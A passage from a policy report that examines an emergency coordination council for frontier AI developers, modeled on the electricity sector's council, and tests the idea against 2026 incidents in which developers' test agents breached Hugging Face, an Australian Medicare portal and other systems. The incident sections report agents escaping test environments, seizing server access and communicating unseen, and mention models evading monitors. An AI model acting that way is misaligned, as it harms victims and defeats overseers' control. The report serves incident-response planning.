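The cybersecurity agency could add frontier developers to the information technology sector. Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so this would not require a presidential designation or a search for a lead agency. But the developers would be a few companies among many, and their chief executives would have no obvious reason to attend. The developers would probably also be subject to that sector's incident-reporting rules.

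An industry council under ANCHOR-CI looks like the best of the quick options. The space industry spans many sectors, which counted against making it a separate sector, but an industry council is meant for industries like that. The agency could instead form a cross-sector council on AI threats, an example the former official suggested. That would help developers plan with banks and utilities, but the group might be too large to handle an emergency at one developer.

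Either council would officially advise the Homeland Security Secretary through the cybersecurity agency's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). Most officials who now deal with AI companies work elsewhere, and they would have to join the meetings for the council to be much use in a crisis.

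The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) created a similar body, whose first members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board apparently ended when the department's advisory bodies were dismantled in 2025. The executives were evidently willing to join, but the next administration can end a body that depends on one secretary's decision.

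A statute would last longer, and it is the only secure way to allow a joint pause. The Defense Production Act may already offer limited protection. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. FEMA used it during COVID-19 to let medical suppliers coordinate. No one has tested whether it would cover a delay in releasing an AI model, and the approval process is too slow to start during an emergency.

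Congress could write a clearer law that lets officials approve a short pause, requires them to attend the discussions and protects the documents. It could also require the government to consult an AI council before using emergency powers, as it did for the electricity council. But Congress has been extending the 2015 act a few months at a time even though the act has support in both parties, so a new antitrust exemption for some of the world's most valuable companies would probably take years.

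## Which features of the electricity council would carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI developers could copy the council's contact lists, emergency calls, exercises and advance agreements fairly easily. Utilities' reasons for helping each other would be harder to reproduce, because AI developers compete directly and the emergency may come from a member's own model. Developers do have an advantage over utilities in that there are only a handful of them and their chief executives can switch off much of what might be doing harm.

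No published work seems to compare the two industries feature by feature. The comparison below is therefore analysis, except where it cites a proposal.

### Rivals with no shared grid

Most utilities have their own territory, so a utility that sends crews to its neighbor loses no customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same people. If one of them withdraws a model, its customers can switch to a competitor the same day, and a competitor that helps it recover quickly gives some of that business back.

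The oil and gas industry is a discouraging precedent, since an official told NIAC that the model had failed there partly because of antitrust law. But banks warn each other about hackers even though they compete for customers. Competition probably does more to limit the help rivals give each other than to stop them sharing information. A developer has good reason to warn a rival about an attacker, since it may later want such a warning itself, but much less reason to lend that rival its best engineers for two weeks.

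Utilities also share wires, and trouble on one network can spread to the next within seconds. AI developers have no equivalent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) examined past crises and concluded that lasting cooperation is more likely when the harm falls on all the major powers equally. That finding is about countries, but it fits companies as well, because an accident that hurts only one developer may look like an opportunity to the others.

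One developer's failure can hurt its rivals. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a jailbreak found against one company's AI agents may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Several developers also rely on the same chips, cloud providers and open-source software. A disaster at one company would probably bring political restrictions on all of them.

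The risk that one company's accident would threaten all the others may be the best foundation for an AI council. Nuclear plants in different states don't usually fail together, but their owners set up a common institute after Three Mile Island because another accident anywhere would have threatened them all. AI executives might come to see their position the same way, though it took a serious accident to convince the nuclear owners.

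If a model failed, its customers might suffer more than other developers would. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned, in a proposal quoted by CyberScoop, that AI is "concentrated among a handful of foundation models", so one attack could spread through several sectors. An AI council would therefore need contacts in banking, power and communications from the start. The electricity council began building such contacts only in 2016. A JPMorgan Chase official who helped form the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure told Utility Dive that many infrastructure operators had become "really good within our silos" but still depended heavily on each other.

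### Crews, money and practice

A line worker from Ohio can repair a pole in Florida on the day they arrive. AI engineers also have portable skills and often move between companies, but each company has its own training software, monitoring tools and security arrangements, which a visitor might need days to learn. A visiting engineer could also see how the host trains its models and use that knowledge at their own company or a later employer. Utilities have few such secrets about poles and wires, so lending AI staff would be more like Cyber Mutual Assistance than like sending crews to repair storm damage.

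Regulators generally let an investor-owned utility recover the reasonable cost of borrowed crews from its customers. AI developers have no captive customers to bill, but the large ones could easily pay for a few visiting experts. They are more likely to underinvest in preparation than to struggle to pay for help. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that society as a whole benefits when a company prepares for an AI emergency, but the company bears the costs, so each is tempted to leave preparation to others.

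The small size of the industry makes it easier for frontier AI developers to share the cost of a standing response team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team costs $12 million a year and would save each of six developers $3 million a year on average. No developer would pay for the team alone, but if they split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million for a $3 million benefit. Six companies can negotiate that split directly and will notice if one of them doesn't pay, which would be much harder for thousands of companies without a regulator or a trade association.

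Utilities also get regular practice. Hurricanes arrive most years, so people learn which contact details are out of date and which commitments a company can't keep. AI incidents have been frequent in 2026, but they vary more than storms do, and most developers have handled theirs largely alone.

Other emergency services also rely on practice. In interviews for *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), first responders described standing relationships with neighboring agencies, procedures written in advance and joint training for events such as mass shootings. Exercises could give AI developers some of this. Developers could also use minor events as practice, for example by holding a short call whenever the same jailbreak works on two companies' models. Even when there was little to discuss, the people on these calls would get to know each other before they had to make a hard decision together.

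### Who is in charge?

Utilities know that DOE leads the federal response to an energy emergency. AI developers deal with several bodies, including the Commerce Department's testing center and the White House task force. By November 2026, the center's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that has lost control of a model needs to know who can make a decision, though informal arrangements may work well day to day.

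A single lead agency may not suit AI, because AI emergencies differ so much. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which discusses gaps in the British government's planning, recommends choosing a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. For example, the FBI might lead when model weights are stolen, and health officials when a model has helped someone make a pathogen. Companies would still want one number to call, answered by someone who could bring in the right agency. The president could arrange this without making AI a critical infrastructure sector, so the lack of a lead agency is probably the easiest of these gaps to close.

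The source of the danger is harder to change. Hurricanes and foreign hackers threaten utilities from outside, which puts the companies and the government on the same side. AI developers face outside threats too. Thieves may want their models, and CyberScoop notes that Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centers. But a developer's own model may also break into other companies' systems, or the model's safeguards may fail. The company that knows most about the emergency may then be at fault.

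Utilities sometimes cause disasters too. A power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric started the 2018 Camp Fire in California, which killed 85 people. Investigators, courts and state regulators, not a council of utility executives, established the company's responsibility. An AI council would probably be no better at investigating its own members.

Besides the voluntary council, utilities also have NERC's binding standards, while AI developers have far fewer binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to ARI. California's law leaves large developers to write most of their own rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the law requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death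 or serious injury.

The reporting duty is still useful to a council, because a company that must tell California about an incident within a day gains less by hiding it from everyone else. But The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency preparedness, points out that reporting an incident is different from responding to it, and that no federal plan governs what happens when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. An AI council could help write that plan. Without binding standards, though, it would depend on executives' goodwill for things that utilities must do by law.

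### What would be easier for AI developers

The electricity council can reach thousands of small utilities only through trade associations, whereas all the leading American AI developers could join one call. On regulation, Dean W. Ball (2025) similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government can follow what frontier firms are doing without a huge increase in staff because there are so few of them.

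A small group of developers could also write better contracts. Six companies form 15 pairs, so their lawyers could write a separate agreement for each pair, covering who may see what, who pays, and who is liable if a visiting expert makes an incident worse. Cyber Mutual Assistance has more than 190 members, or about 18,000 pairs, which is one reason it uses a common non-disclosure agreement and leaves the other terms for later.

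The number of frontier developers may grow. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much within a year, so many more companies could afford it. Developers in China would presumably stay outside an American council, as would anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model. A council of the current leading developers could coordinate quite well on the newest models but have little influence over slightly older ones. It would need to review its membership every year or so, and the leading developers shouldn't control that review, since they might prefer to keep newcomers out.

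The other advantage is that an AI chief executive can halt a training run, cut off a group of customers or withdraw a model within hours, as long as the model runs on computers the company controls. A utility executive cannot stop a hurricane, and repairing the damage takes thousands of people. An AI council would therefore need fewer crews than the electricity council does, and more of its work would be deciding what to stop.

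This ability has limits. A company can't recall weights it has published or that someone has stolen. Turning off a model could also cause another emergency if hospitals, banks or government agencies depend on it. Grid operators face a similar choice when they cut power to some neighborhoods to save the rest of the network, and they have procedures for deciding who loses power first. AI developers would be wise to decide in advance which customers keep a restricted version of a model and which lose access completely.

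### What could AI developers lend each other?

There seems to be no published plan for AI mutual assistance modeled on utilities. The closest is *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), in which Felstead suggests that rival developers share reports of incidents and near misses, test each other's models and pool computing capacity. The paper is mainly about safety research and antitrust law, so applying these suggestions to an emergency, as in the table, is this report's own analysis.

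| Resource | When it would help | Main obstacle | Could a rival lend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | One attacker is targeting several developers | They may reveal the sender's own weakness | Yes, almost immediately |
| Incident responders | The host's security staff are exhausted or lack a skill | Visitors may see trade secrets | Yes, mainly as advisers |
| Evaluation staff | The host needs a second opinion on what a model can do | The lender learns about an unreleased product | Yes, through restricted access |
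| Use of a defensive model | The host can't trust its own model to inspect its code | The code may pass through the lender's servers | Often |
| Spare computing capacity | The host needs to finish large tests quickly | The host's weights may have to leave its own machines | Sometimes |
| Model weights | Rarely | The owner could lose its most valuable asset | No |
| Privileged access to a rival's systems | The host can't trust its own administrators or tools | It exposes almost everything the company has | Almost never |

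Threat indicators are the easiest kind of help for developers to give each other, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to share them. Fire and police departments distinguish between mutual aid, which an agency has to request, and automatic aid, which a neighboring agency provides immediately. Developers could share indicators automatically and provide all other help on request, so that they could send warnings without meeting first.

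Evaluation staff are the next most promising resource to share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025 without handing over the weights. In an emergency, a developer could give a rival's testers temporary access to its model through an isolated connection and ask them a narrow question, such as whether a repaired safeguard works. Outside testers might notice problems that the developer's own team had stopped looking for.

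Incident responders could join a call and suggest what to check while the host's employees did all the typing. For more sensitive work, each company could name a few people in advance who would not work on competing products for, say, six months after a visit. Good engineers might not want that duty, so a developer would probably need to pay them well or borrow engineers from a security firm.

Computing capacity is the most interchangeable resource that developers could lend each other. Suppose a developer needs 2,000 extra chips for three days to retest a repaired model. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, the 144,000 chip-hours would cost $432,000, which is not much for a large developer. But the test would put the model's weights on the lender's machines. Companies already accept this risk in normal business. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google, a direct competitor. These companies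 rely on contracts and security controls that take time to arrange, so developers would have to prepare them before an emergency. Borrowed chips would be easier to use for work that doesn't need the weights, such as searching billions of lines of logs.

Lending access to a model has no real parallel among utilities. If a developer suspected that its model had tampered with its code, it could use a rival's model for an independent inspection. The rival could sell or lend this service without handing over its weights. The inspecting model could also be wrong, so people would still need to check the important findings.

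Weights and privileged access differ from other kinds of help because a company can't take them back once it has shared them. If someone copied the weights during an emergency, the helper would have caused a second emergency. An independent evaluator or a government team would be a better choice of helper when the host company couldn't trust its own administrators, although the company would still have to trust the helper's security.

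OpenAI has promised more than any of this. Its charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise shows that a developer can at least imagine helping a rival in extreme circumstances. But it applies when a rival is close to success, not when it has had an accident, and it doesn't specify what the assistance would be, so it would be of little practical use to a competitor whose model had escaped.

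### Has anyone proposed a council like this?

Several proposals borrow from critical infrastructure, but none seems to name the electricity council. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* comes closest. It cites three models of coordination: sector risk management agencies such as DOE, international rules for reporting disease outbreaks, and the nuclear industry's scale for classifying accidents.

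Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would improve the scenarios. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

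The registry would fix a weakness in the council's approach, since the council's playbook isn't public and utilities face no consequences for ignoring it. Companies are less likely to adopt the bonds voluntarily. Mengesha acknowledges that they resist fixed triggers because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Filing the plans without bonds would still be worthwhile, because two companies could discover before a crisis that each was expecting the other to act first.

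Mehta proposes an early-warning system for models that developers use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangers to a federal coordinator, which would send each report to a working group with a prepared response. He compares the groups to the sector-based coordination of critical infrastructure. The coordinator would judge how far the damage could spread partly by using a score:

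effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely connected models. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 would score 8 percent of its training compute. If the company then connected it to enough systems to raise its reach to 0.5, the score would rise to 40 percent. An isolated model would score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the most capable ones, which could gain reach quickly. The score is a rough guide at best, but it gives a coordinator some reason to call one company before another. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because no agency yet has the authority to require these reports.

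Chatham House makes the most direct case for companies acting together. It recommends that they build emergency channels into industry associations and work with governments and each other on "synchronized responses" at agreed red lines, including shutting down models. This resembles the electricity executives' calls, though the resulting decision would be more drastic.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control, and draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for stronger protection of model weights. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues that two of this year's AI agent incidents exposed poor coordination among the organizations responsible.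 It recommends that independent responders write a procedure together, and notes that Israeli and Jordanian responders once practiced such a procedure for an earthquake. If those responders could agree on a procedure, commercial rivalry alone shouldn't stop six AI companies from doing the same.

### A member with something to hide

The most serious objection to an AI council is that developers may conceal information. A developer whose model has caused harm may fear lawsuits, new rules and the loss of customers, so the executive with the most useful information could have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Chatham House notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their models can do and security reasons to hide their weaknesses. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises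 in which governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share.

Mandatory reporting, outside auditors and protected whistleblowers can all help bring an incident to light without relying on the developer to volunteer it. Competition helps too, because a rival whose systems are under attack by another developer's agents has no reason to stay silent. Mehta would keep the groups that handle reports independent of the company concerned, and would let developers' staff rotate through them only if rules required them to step aside from their own company's cases.

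The developer of the model involved in an incident has to take part in the response, because it may be the only one able to shut the model down. A sensible rule would let its chief executive attend to answer questions and carry out agreed measures, while others judged how serious the incident was. But a council can only respond to incidents it learns about, so if developers would conceal most serious accidents, it would do little good until stronger reporting laws were in place.

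### Capture and collusion

Regular private meetings could make officials too sympathetic to the companies they are supposed to watch. This is already a concern with the electricity council, and it is probably worse in AI, where the government's testers have little money and the companies employ many of the experts. Officials may start to accept the executives' view of which risks are realistic simply because they hear it most often.

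Some remedies are simple. The council could keep legislation, contracts and export rules off its agenda, reserve seats for people who don't work for developers, and publish a record of each emergency after a delay. It could also have its own staff instead of borrowing lobbyists. These measures would make the companies' influence easier to see, though they wouldn't remove it. Without a council, executives would still have private access to officials, as they did at the White House in September, and fewer people would know what they discussed.

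Officials could also misuse the council. An administration that can hold back a company's model could use an emergency call to press the company for favors unrelated to safety. Independent members and a written record, which would protect the public from the companies, would also protect the companies from this pressure.

A joint pause could look like collusion, and Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation even if the companies would win. Ball thinks developers need a government or private intermediary even to share safety information. A cautious council would have an official and an antitrust lawyer on every call, share facts about the danger, and let each company decide what to do with its own models.

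A registry like Mengesha's could help by letting companies state in advance when they would pause, without promising each other anything. They would still face some legal risk, because a court can sometimes infer an agreement from matching behavior and a history of private meetings. Some of the suspicion would be justified, since a three-month pause that the leaders could survive might ruin a smaller competitor. Someone other than the leaders should therefore confirm that the danger is real.

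### Incidents that take minutes

Some incidents may be over before chief executives can be reached. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide what to do. For accidental ones, such as many agents interacting in ways nobody planned, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt stock trading after a sudden fall in prices. For example, a developer might cut its agents' network connection if more than ten of them contacted an unapproved address within a minute.

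The electricity industry already divides its emergency work by how quickly a response is needed. Protective equipment disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, control-room staff balance the grid over the next minutes, and the chief executives on the council usually get involved hours later. An AI council could agree beforehand on when automatic shutdowns should happen, then deal with questions that take longer to resolve, such as whether other companies have the same problem and when it is safe to restart.

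Slower decisions may matter more when a model is deliberately resisting control. For those cases, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and data centers. For the most severe class of cases, he would accept shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and utility executives would have to help do it. The chief executives involved should meet and plan for that decision before a crisis.

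The weak point is detection. A circuit breaker that trips too easily will annoy customers until somebody disables it, and a capable model might learn to stay just below the limit that trips it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside his framework. Executives can pay for better monitoring and insist that nobody turns it off, but reaching each other faster won't help if nobody detects the incident.

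### A self-regulator instead?

The main rival idea in 2026 was a self-regulator for frontier AI, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Lawfare, the idea went from an article in April to a White House review in July, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted such a body running by the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published similar calls for regulation within five weeks.

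Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The White House accord in September was lighter, with each company hiring its own auditor.

Unlike a voluntary council, a self-regulator would have permanent staff, prior knowledge of the models and eventually the power to keep a model off the market. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare company-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the firms they rated. They add that a self-regulator would become a major target for spies, and that experts don't yet have reliable ways to measure how dangerous a model is. They want neutral money to pay for the standards, and want companies to promise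 funding and access together so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) rated several ways of making AI developers more secure. It judged that voluntary collaboration with government would achieve low security and low compliance, that industry certification would do slightly better, and that government-enforced standards would do best but cost companies the most. These ratings are expert judgments about protecting models, not measurements of crisis response, so they are weak evidence about the value of emergency calls. They do suggest that a council would be a poor substitute for enforced standards.

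The electricity industry has both a coordinating council and a self-regulator. NERC is a kind of self-regulator, which the industry funds and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees, and the council works alongside it. AI developers could set up a council within weeks and a self-regulator over a year or two, and the regulator's staff could eventually join the council's calls. If the council came first, though, companies and officials might use it as a reason to delay the regulator.

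## Would such a council have changed the AI incidents of 2026?

A standing council would probably have helped OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face realize several days sooner that OpenAI's agents had carried out the July breach. It would not have prevented the breach unless OpenAI had acted on earlier warning signs. It would have made less difference in the breach of an Australian government portal, because most of the delay in that case came before OpenAI had told anyone outside the company.

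### Five incidents by date

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In June another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, Mission Local reported. An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini was also not publicly confirmed until September.

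The table counts days from the start of each event. A dash stands for a step with no firm date.

| Incident | Event | Developer made the connection | Victim told | Government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20, day 9 | July 20, day 9 | By July 16, day 5, by Hugging Face | July 16, day 5, by Hugging Face; July 21, day 10, by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12, day 55 | September 10, day 84 | The same email, since the victim was an agency | Late September, day 97 or later |
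| German website (OpenAI) | May | — | — | — | September, day 93 or later |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | — | July 30, day 91 to 120 |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | — | — | — | September, day 93 or later |

The Australian documents use local time, which puts the Medicare breach on June 19 and makes the gap 83 days.

OpenAI is the main source for when it learned what its agents had done at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The review examined how the agents behaved but did not determine when OpenAI became aware of that behavior, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

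Sources disagree even on when the companies first made contact. OpenAI's technical report dates it to July 17, when OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Four people, including a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the companies first communicated on July 20, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The earlier contact may have been a routine inquiry that never reached the people investigating the attack.

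### Would the electricity council's trigger have worked?

On July 13, the Hugging Face breach probably met none of the electricity council's three conditions for a crisis. An unknown intruder had entered one company's systems, and no essential service had failed. The Medicare breach, which involved a statistics portal and no known patient records, would have looked even less like a national emergency.

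An AI council that copied those conditions would therefore probably have done nothing until July 20. It would need a lower threshold, but it couldn't summon chief executives every time an agent misbehaved. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A duty officer could handle most such reports and call in executives for a few.

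### The first 72 hours, as they happened

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face says it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The 72 hours here start at noon UTC on Monday, July 13, which assumes the company had detected the intrusion by then.

During those three days Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. When it tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

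On Thursday, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but it still didn't know which model the agents used. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face had no emergency number for reaching all the labs at once.

OpenAI had not made the connection by the end of the 72 hours. On Sunday, July 19, its monitoring system flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On Monday they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies could then see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

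### The same 72 hours with a council

The following account is hypothetical. It assumes that:

- the council has a duty officer at all hours, and companies that are not members can call
- Hugging Face calls within four hours of noon on Monday
- a suspicion that a frontier developer's agent is responsible is enough to trigger a response
- Hugging Face can identify the suspicious server and account names by Tuesday
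- each developer has someone who can search its test records for those names within a day
- OpenAI finds the match and admits it
- a federal official can join a call at short notice, and lawyers have already approved the exchange of technical evidence.

| Time | Hypothetical response |
|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | The duty officer alerts every developer's emergency contact and the federal government |
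| Monday night | One developer gives Hugging Face's investigators approved access to a model that can analyze the attack |
| Tuesday | Hugging Face sends the server and account names, and the developers search their records |
| Wednesday | OpenAI finds its own server on the list, stops the tests, and tells Hugging Face and the government |
| Thursday morning | Executives and officials hold a joint call about who else may be affected, what other developers should check, and what each company will tell the public |

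In this scenario, OpenAI makes the connection on July 15, five days earlier than it actually did. The result depends most on how quickly each side can search its records. If Hugging Face couldn't supply the names until July 16, OpenAI would find the match on about July 17, three days early. If OpenAI's search took six days, the council would save no time. OpenAI actually made the connection within about a day of its July 19 alert, but its staff knew from the alert where to look.

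The five days would not have undone the breach, because the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13. But the five days would probably have spared OpenAI some trouble, since agents gained more access to its own systems on July 19. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 28 that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and the owners of those accounts could have learned of this sooner.

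A faster call might have limited the breach itself if Hugging Face detected it during the weekend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's statement that it detected the attack "earlier this week", unless an automated alert flagged the attack on Saturday and investigators recognized it on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

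A council might have helped more by warning other developers than by saving five days. OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's head of safeguards said the attack had also led his company to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic found none. A council could have asked every developer to start such a search on the same day and report back by a set date.

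OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, security experts and the affected companies, but no government agency or rival developer. OpenAI may have contacted some privately, but three days after its announcement, AI executives were still publicly demanding details (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On July 31, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

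### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had two better chances to prevent the breach. On June 27 its security software detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, then resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day, three days before they attacked Hugging Face.

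OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time that agents were communicating with each other. Senator Josh Hawley has accused the company of knowingly letting the tests continue despite rogue behavior. The published evidence shows that some staff had seen signs of trouble, but it does not show how much senior executives knew.

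A council couldn't have noticed the problem for OpenAI. It might have helped if its members had already agreed to report any suspected escape from a test environment to the duty officer. On July 5 that officer could have asked whether the tests were still running and whether anyone outside the security team had approved restarting them. An experienced outsider might have persuaded OpenAI to wait a week. But a team that thinks it has an ordinary server problem won't report it under a rule about escaped agents, so the rule has to list the warning signs staff will see.

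OpenAI says it is writing such a rule for itself, with set severity levels and clearer authority to stop a test. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, better monitoring at one company would have done more than a council, though it is easier to design monitoring for an attack that has already happened.

### Where the time went in Australia

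It took about 93 days for news of the Medicare breach to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* make it possible to divide up that time:

- For up to 55 days, OpenAI had not identified the breach in its records.
- For at least 29 more days, it knew but did not tell Australia.
- For the last nine days, the news was making its way through the Australian government.

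OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security problems. The agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the claim the following Monday. The national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also did not hear for nine days.

A council that knew whom to contact could have cut those nine days to a few hours, reducing the total by about a tenth. It would have needed contacts in foreign governments, since information an American council shared with American officials wouldn't necessarily reach the Australian government.

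The cause of the 29-day delay is harder to identify. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. A council rule requiring notice even with partial information would have addressed both problems if OpenAI had followed it. A council could have shortened the first 55 days only by making OpenAI search its records sooner.

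OpenAI's reporting has since improved without a council. Shortly before the hearing, it found another breach, of a New South Wales government system, and notified the state within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring of models during tests. The case shows that a developer can decide on its own to report quickly, though one case under intense public scrutiny doesn't prove the change will last.

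### Would a legal duty to report do more?

A well-written reporting law would probably do more than a council in most of these cases, because it could apply to companies that would rather say nothing. The laws American states had passed by July were too narrow for that. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a state hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

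Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may not know whether an incident meets all these conditions, and therefore whether it must report it, until it has investigated.

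California's deadline would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case even if the law had applied. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, unless someone's life is in imminent danger. Counting from July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4, two weeks after it told the public. In the Medicare case, the deadline would have been August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which would then have had to tell the Australians.

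When reporting quickly might interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and the details later. They want the laws to cover unreleased models and unexpected security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. Under such a law with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to give notice of its July 5 discovery by July 8, three days before the attack.

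A reporting law whose deadline starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to search thoroughly, so the law also has to require monitoring. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Severe penalties for companies that report their own mistakes could make other companies less willing to search their old tests. Penalties should fall mainly on companies that hide an incident or fail to monitor their models.

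OpenAI now supports mandatory reporting in Australia and has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may also prefer rules that bind its competitors over voluntary disclosures that embarrass only itself. The White House task force is working on national reporting standards. Even with a mandatory reporting law, a council would still be useful for connecting a victim with the engineers who can stop an attack.

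### The minimum design

These cases call for something much smaller than the electricity council, but with a lower threshold for action and a firm deadline.

| Part | Minimum | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American developer of frontier agents, with an emergency line open to any victim | Hugging Face suspected a frontier lab but didn't know which one |
| Government counterpart | One federal office that answers at all hours and has contacts in other governments | OpenAI's notice to Australia went to a public inbox |
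| Trigger for the duty officer | A suspicion that an agent has escaped a test or entered a system without permission | OpenAI found a compromised server on July 5 |
| Trigger for an executives' call | An attack by agents of unknown origin, an attack still under way, or similar signs at two developers | Nobody knew who had attacked Hugging Face |
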